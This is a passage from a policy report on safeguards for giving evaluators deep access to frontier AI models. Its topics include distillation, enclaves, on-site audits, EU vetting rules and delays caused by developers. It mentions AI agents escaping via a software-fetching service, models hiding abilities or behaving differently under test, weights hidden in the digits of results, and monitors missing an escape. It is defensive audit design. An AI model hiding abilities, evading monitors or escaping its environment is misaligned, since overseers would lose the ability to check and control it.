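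The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to change its security design within competition law and had never raised security concerns about the commitment. Critics added that the commitment required equal access but not kernel access. Microsoft could have moved its own security products out of the kernel and offered everyone a safer interface. Apple had started moving Mac security software out of the kernel in 2019.

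Moving security software out of the kernel has drawbacks, because software inside the kernel can start earlier and is harder for malware to switch off. Microsoft may also have expected security companies to complain, as some had when it restricted the kernel in 2006. But in 2025, with the commitment still in place, it began testing a way for their software to run outside the kernel. This weakens the claim that Microsoft had no choice under European law.

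Microsoft had certified CrowdStrike's kernel software, but not the frequent updates it loaded. A rival or evaluator with deep access to an AI developer's systems could likewise pass a security check and later cause an accident by changing something the check did not cover.

### How distillation works

A rival can use distillation to copy a model's skills without a court order. In distillation, the rival trains a "student" model on examples from a strong "teacher" model.

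The rival starts with its own model, the student, and a set of questions on a subject where it wants that model to improve. It sends the questions to the frontier model, the teacher, discards poor answers and trains the student to reproduce the rest. For each token in an answer, training imposes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the student assigned to that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 4.6 for a probability of 1% and about 0.7 for 50%. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty, so the student becomes more likely to answer new questions in a similar way to the teacher.

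AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. In a later project, researchers from the university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents on programming problems.

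The main gain for a rival is that it can train a model many times on one answer that was expensive to produce. It saves some of the work of writing and checking examples, and can put selected skills into a model that is cheaper to run. It does not receive the teacher model's weights or full range of abilities, and it still needs a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

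### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that a single account could look like an ordinary customer's.

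These figures come from Anthropic, the accuser, and measure how much the companies collected, not how much their models improved. Anthropic also argued that distilled models may lack the original's safeguards. That would make copying a danger to the public as well as a commercial loss, although a developer can add its own safeguards to a distilled model.

On 8 September three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. American officials had warned at talks in Chengdu in July that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property.

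AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials at those talks defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against genuine theft, but promised nothing specific. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers elsewhere use it too. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, so a company that distills their models may be breaking a contract without committing a crime. In its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation but does not tell companies to use American models.

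Prominent American developers are also building products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. But using weights that their owners released for that purpose is quite different from collecting a model's answers through fake accounts.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. All three were unnamed, and none offered evidence showing how much each factor contributed.

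### What the copying says about mandated access

Developers might argue that if rivals already copy models without permission, a legal right of access would make the copying worse. The accusations give this argument some support, because they suggest that rivals want a model's answers enough to break the terms of service to get them. Developers can now close suspicious accounts, but they might lose that defence if a law obliged them to serve rivals. Such a law would be especially damaging if it also gave rivals access to the model's full reasoning.

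But the alleged copying relied on large numbers of answers from models already on sale, so it is weak evidence about the risks of letting an assistant connect to a phone, or of giving access to an auditor who does not build competing models. A rival with a legal right to access would also have to identify itself and could lose that right if it broke the rules, whereas someone using a fake account risks losing only the account. Access to ordinary answers, with a cap on volume and a ban on training, might add little to what rivals can already get.

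Supporters of mandated access might argue that refusing access protects little because rivals copy anyway. This argument is most convincing for the text output of public models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, yet it says Chinese companies collected millions of Claude's answers. But because of the refusal, they had to find thousands of accounts and risk losing them. Chinese models might have improved faster if their developers could have bought the same answers openly.

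Distilling a public model does not give a competitor the model's weights, and a competitor cannot distil an unreleased model or a version with reduced safeguards without some way to use it. Refusing access to the weights and to these models therefore still protects much of what developers keep private, even from a competitor that has collected many answers from the public model.

The strength of either argument depends on how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. If it is the main reason, American models' answers are very valuable to rivals, and the current restrictions are failing to protect them. If it is a minor factor, giving rivals more answers would do less harm, so withholding them would also achieve less. A developer could find out by training two otherwise identical models, one with answers from American models and one without, but the companies best placed to run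 that experiment have little reason to publish the result.

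## Safeguards for deep access

An evaluator can read a model's activations, compute its gradients and fine-tune it while the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. The four main ways to arrange this are a hosted interface, evaluator code run inside the developer's environment, a secure enclave, and supervised work on the developer's premises. All four stop the evaluator from leaving with an ordinary file of weights, but they differ in what each side can see and how freely the evaluator can work.

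### A hosted interface

A hosted white-box interface works like an ordinary API with more commands. The evaluator sends an input with an instruction, such as to return one layer's activations or to weaken an internal signal before the model answers. The developer's server checks that the evaluator's account permits the operation, runs the model and sends back the results. For fine-tuning, the evaluator uploads training examples and the server trains a separate copy, which the evaluator tests through the same interface. The developer then deletes the copy.

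The developer keeps control of the logins and logs, but the activations leave its systems, so it would need to cap how many the evaluator can collect. The developer also has to build and secure each command, and Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack staff with the experience or time to put such safeguards in place. Researchers can't use a method that needs a command the developer hasn't built, which rules out some of the newest work.

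Parts of this design already exist. Tlaie and Farrell point to NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric, academic tools that let researchers run experiments on the internals of large models hosted elsewhere. Those models are openly available, so the tools show that remote study works but not that it protects secrets. Companies have also let ordinary customers pay to fine-tune closed models, including GPT-4o. No developer appears to have published a trial in which an outside evaluator read a closed frontier model's activations through a hosted interface.

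For some tests, a narrow interface may be enough. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small classifiers to detect lies told by four openly available language models. The most important improvement came from using activations from one layer near the output. They averaged these activations over each reply, so an interface would need to return only one list of numbers per reply rather than one per token. Access mattered more for detecting when a developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Early layers helped most in that task, though the models tested were tiny.

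### Evaluator code on the developer's machines

In this approach, the developer runs the evaluator's code on the model. The developer supplies documentation and a mock model, which accepts the same commands but contains nothing secret. The evaluator writes and debugs a test on the mock, then submits the code. The developer's staff read the code and run it on isolated machines that hold the real model. The results go into a holding area, and a reviewer decides which ones to release.

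The evaluator can use methods that no interface designer foresaw, and raw activations never have to leave the developer's servers. A hacker who broke into the evaluator's office would find code and approved results. Reviewers could still miss data hidden in those results. For example, the last digits of accuracy scores printed to 15 decimal places could contain fragments of the weights. Rounding the scores to three digits would remove most of the space for hidden data.

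*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) objects that many proposals for secure audits protect the developer's model but not the evaluator's tests, which are also confidential. If the developer trained its next model on those tests, even by accident, they would be useless.

The main drawback is delay. It affects exploratory research most, because each result suggests the next experiment and each experiment needs approval. The approach does work in medicine. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes MedPerf, a platform that evaluates medical AI on private data without the data leaving the institution that holds it. But MedPerf protects patient records, so it provides little evidence about how well reviewers would spot stolen weights.

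### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can hide the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer. Its chip encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key, which it creates at start-up and destroys when it stops. The chip also produces a hash, a short fingerprint of the software it is running, and signs it with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned in. An evaluation then takes four steps:

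1. One party rents the machine and starts the enclave. This gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off.
2. Both parties request the signed fingerprint and compare it with that of the software they agreed to trust.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the test. Either may black out secret parts of its code if a checking program confirms that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
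4. Both approve the code. The enclave runs it, releases the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tested AI evaluation in a secure enclave with staff from the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The test used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of a secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to move the files, compute and return the results. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

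In 2026 Google DeepMind used an enclave to let outsiders test a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, brought unpublished prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, and Singapore's AI safety institute brought its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

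The evaluators' side of that bargain was weaker. An enclave's secrecy depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against its users. In this trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the fingerprint. Some of its code was also proprietary, so nobody outside the company could fully check it. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose these limits and say that AVERI accepted them.

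Encryption slows the computing by less than 5%. The larger burden is the time lawyers and engineers spend agreeing on terms and code. The trial used a single chip with 80 GB of memory. A 1 TB model would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights, and the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. Both trials only sent in prompts and collected answers, so neither tested white-box methods. To follow up a surprising result, an evaluator would have to get new code approved.

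Hiding the test from the developer also removes a safeguard. A developer that can't see the prompts can't notice someone using a model with reduced safeguards to plan a real attack. It has to rely on reading the code beforehand, and the evaluator may have blacked out part of that code.

### Work on the developer's premises

For on-site work, the developer screens named visitors, gives them company computers and supervises them. The visitors read confidential documents in a review room, run tests on internal machines and submit their notes for checking before they leave. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use document rooms, escorts and staff screening, and can ban visitors' own devices from the wireless network.

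Allowing access only on site makes a stolen password much less useful. But limits on files cannot stop visitors from remembering what they read and overhear. Brundage and colleagues define "clean teams" as people who see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions. An evaluation firm could use such a team to keep one developer's methods away from staff who advise another. On-site work also takes a lot of staff time, and it excludes research that needs months of computing or an evaluator's own specialised systems.

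OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face led to a real-world test of on-site review. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The original plan allowed two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the data was insufficient.

The investigation's terms were narrow. Goyal and colleagues report that it covered seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. That statement helps readers judge the redactions, but it can't make up for experiments the researchers were unable to run. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges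 independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data.

Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site evaluation the most secure format but say it is not yet feasible, because governments may suspect foreign inspectors of espionage and no international body exists to send them. The visit to OpenAI shows that on-site evaluation is feasible when the developer consents and the visitors raise no such suspicion.

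### RUSI's matrix and division of controls

The RUSI taskforce's access-risk matrix rates how much each kind of access would help with each kind of harm. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps but is not the main route, and "low" means it contributes little. A dash means the taskforce gave no rating.

| Access to | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Jailbreak | Weapon-isation | Accidental exposure | Stolen login | Lingering access |
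|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, reading | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, changing | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
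| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The matrix rates what an evaluator can access but doesn't account for how. The four designs above are meant to make reading internals less risky than its "high" rating for theft suggests. They offer less protection against accidental exposure, for which training data and evaluation results are also rated "high", because an evaluator usually has to keep some results to write a report.

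Hurel and colleagues also list controls for each risk and say who is responsible for them. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls, including enclaves, multifactor login and automatic expiry of accounts. Responsibility is joint for all the contractual controls, such as duties to destroy data and report breaches, and for nearly all the procedural ones, such as staff screening and security training. The only procedural control the developer runs alone is a need-to-know rule for access, with a review of query patterns.

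None of the controls is the evaluator's sole responsibility. This is an odd gap, since METR lost its API key from a server that only its own staff could have secured. Hurel and colleagues propose a security assessment of each evaluator before access begins, which would help if it covered laptops, personal cloud accounts and stored results. Giving the developer every technical control is a sensible way to protect its systems, but it also gives the developer many ways to slow an audit.

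### How the EU vets researchers

EU law already requires some large companies to share confidential data with outsiders. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give vetted researchers data for studying "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health.

The Digital Services Coordinator, a public authority in the country where the company is established, decides who qualifies. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also request only the data the project needs, show that they can keep it secure and publish their results free of charge. The coordinator can end their access if they stop meeting these conditions.

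More detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, let the coordinator require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, where each person has their own login and the operator keeps records of access. The operator must also provide enough computing power for the project. This matters for AI audits because a developer could comply with an order for white-box access but supply too few chips for the access to be useful.

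The Act also limits how a company can object. The company has 15 days to request a change, and can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would cause significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide suitable data, and the coordinator has 15 days to decide. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could object to sending out activations, but would have to offer an alternative, such as running the evaluator's code itself.

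The researcher access system in Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is a better guide to procedure than to security. It is only a year old, and it covers platform data, which a thief couldn't run the way they could run a stolen AI model. Its ban on commercial interests would also exclude many private auditors. Access rights still need enforcement. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data under another part of Article 40.

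### A four-week white-box audit

Suppose a law requires a white-box audit of an unreleased model whose weights take up 1 TB. Five named auditors have 20 business days to find out whether the model is hiding an ability to carry out cyberattacks and whether it behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. The EU's Code of Practice treats that period as adequate for most evaluations.

Before the audit, the developer screens the five auditors and agrees on a test plan with them. Each gets an account that requires a physical security key, works only on dedicated machines at the developer's premises and expires on the last day. Those machines have no open internet connection. The auditors' software comes from a fixed set of files copied in beforehand, because OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that fetched software for them.

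In the first week, the auditors run ordinary prompts and check their tools. In the second, they train classifiers on the model's activations to look for signs that it recognises when it is being tested. In the third, they fine-tune a separate copy to see whether hidden hacking skills appear, and the developer deletes that copy afterwards. In the last week, they repeat tests that gave doubtful results and write their report. A monitoring system tracks the model's actions and the auditors' programs throughout, and staff on duty can stop either.

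The auditors may take out 50 MB of reviewed output a week, or 200 MB over four weeks, which is 0.02% of the model's size. Copying all the weights at that rate would take 20,000 weeks, about 380 years. Even the last layer, at about 1.1 GB, is more than five times the four-week total.

The limit still allows research. If the model is 8,192 wide and each activation takes two bytes, one layer's activations averaged over a reply take up about 16 KB. Averages for 3,000 replies, the most that Goyal and colleagues used per model to detect lies, would take up 49 MB.

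Reviewing the 50 MB of output by hand would take about 14 people working full time. As plain text, 50 MB is roughly 8 million words, and one person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours would get through 600,000. Most of the output would therefore have to be rounded numbers in a fixed format that software can check, with perhaps 1 or 2 MB of text for people to read.

| Claim | Controls that answer it | What remains open |
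|---|---|---|
| Outsiders will steal the model | Weights stay put; weekly output limit and review | Methods that auditors remember; small secrets hidden in results |
| Outsiders will be hacked | Physical keys, on-site machines and expiring accounts | Notes and results stored at the auditor's office |
| Outsiders will misuse or mishandle dangerous capabilities | Named staff, test plan, no open internet, live monitoring | A dangerous answer that an auditor memorises; an escape that monitors miss |
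| Disclosed details will help attackers | Documents read on site; output review | Findings in the report |
| Attackers will enter through the access channel | Dedicated machines, separate from other systems; expiring accounts | Unknown flaws in the isolation; malicious code that reviewers miss |

The controls are most effective against theft of the weights and least effective against disclosure of vulnerabilities. An output limit can't stop a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards from leaking, because the prompt might be only a few hundred bytes long and the auditors may need to describe it so that the developer can fix the problem. Until it has fixed the flaw, the developer could keep the exact prompt on its own system and let the auditors take away only a general description.

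Small limits on output size also do little to prevent imitation of the model. At four bytes per token, 200 MB could hold about 50 million tokens of the model's answers, which would be useful for distillation. The fixed format for most of the output prevents this better than the size limit does.

### When controls become obstacles

A developer that approves an audit's people, code, output and timetable can obstruct the audit without refusing it. Suppose the developer takes two business days to approve each program and two more to release the results. If each experiment depends on the results of the previous one, an audit of 20 business days has room for five experiments. The developer may have good reasons for each delay, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

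A deadline for the developer to approve code would help, but approving the code automatically after the deadline would be dangerous, since it might contain a real attack. A safer rule would add a day to the audit for every day the developer was late and hold back the model's release until the audit ended, so that the developer would lose time by delaying. The developer could avoid some delays by approving standard tools before the audit starts. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards that could support this.

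Appeals need to be quick as well. The Digital Services Act allows 15 days for an objection and 15 more for a decision, which would use up an entire four-week audit. A referee with technical knowledge and permission to see the disputed material could decide within a day or two, and the developer would have to offer an alternative whenever it refused a request on security grounds. Developers need a right of appeal too, for instance when an auditor keeps asking for data unrelated to the test plan. The appeals committee of the American locksmith registry is a precedent.

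Sometimes evaluators could be given more queries and computing power instead of deeper access. Goyal and colleagues found that these could partly replace deeper access, and that they mattered more than access for measuring a classifier's fairness. But a regulator shouldn't accept many extra prompts in place of fine-tuning when testing whether a model has a hidden ability.

A neutral host would take the daily decisions away from the developer. *TRUCE* (2024) describes a trusted third party that receives both the model and the test and runs the evaluation. This would keep the developer from seeing the questions or slowing the work. However, a host that served several developers would hold copies of all their weights. *TRUCE* also describes running the evaluation in an enclave, so that the host's staff could not read the model or the test. Nobody has yet shown this working for white-box tests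 on the largest models.

A cheaper option is to leave the model with the developer and have an independent body staff the output review and keep the access logs. The developer could still stop a run in an emergency, but it would have to record a reason that the independent body could check. The outside reviewers would see sensitive results, so they would need the same screening as the auditors, but they would not need access to the weights.
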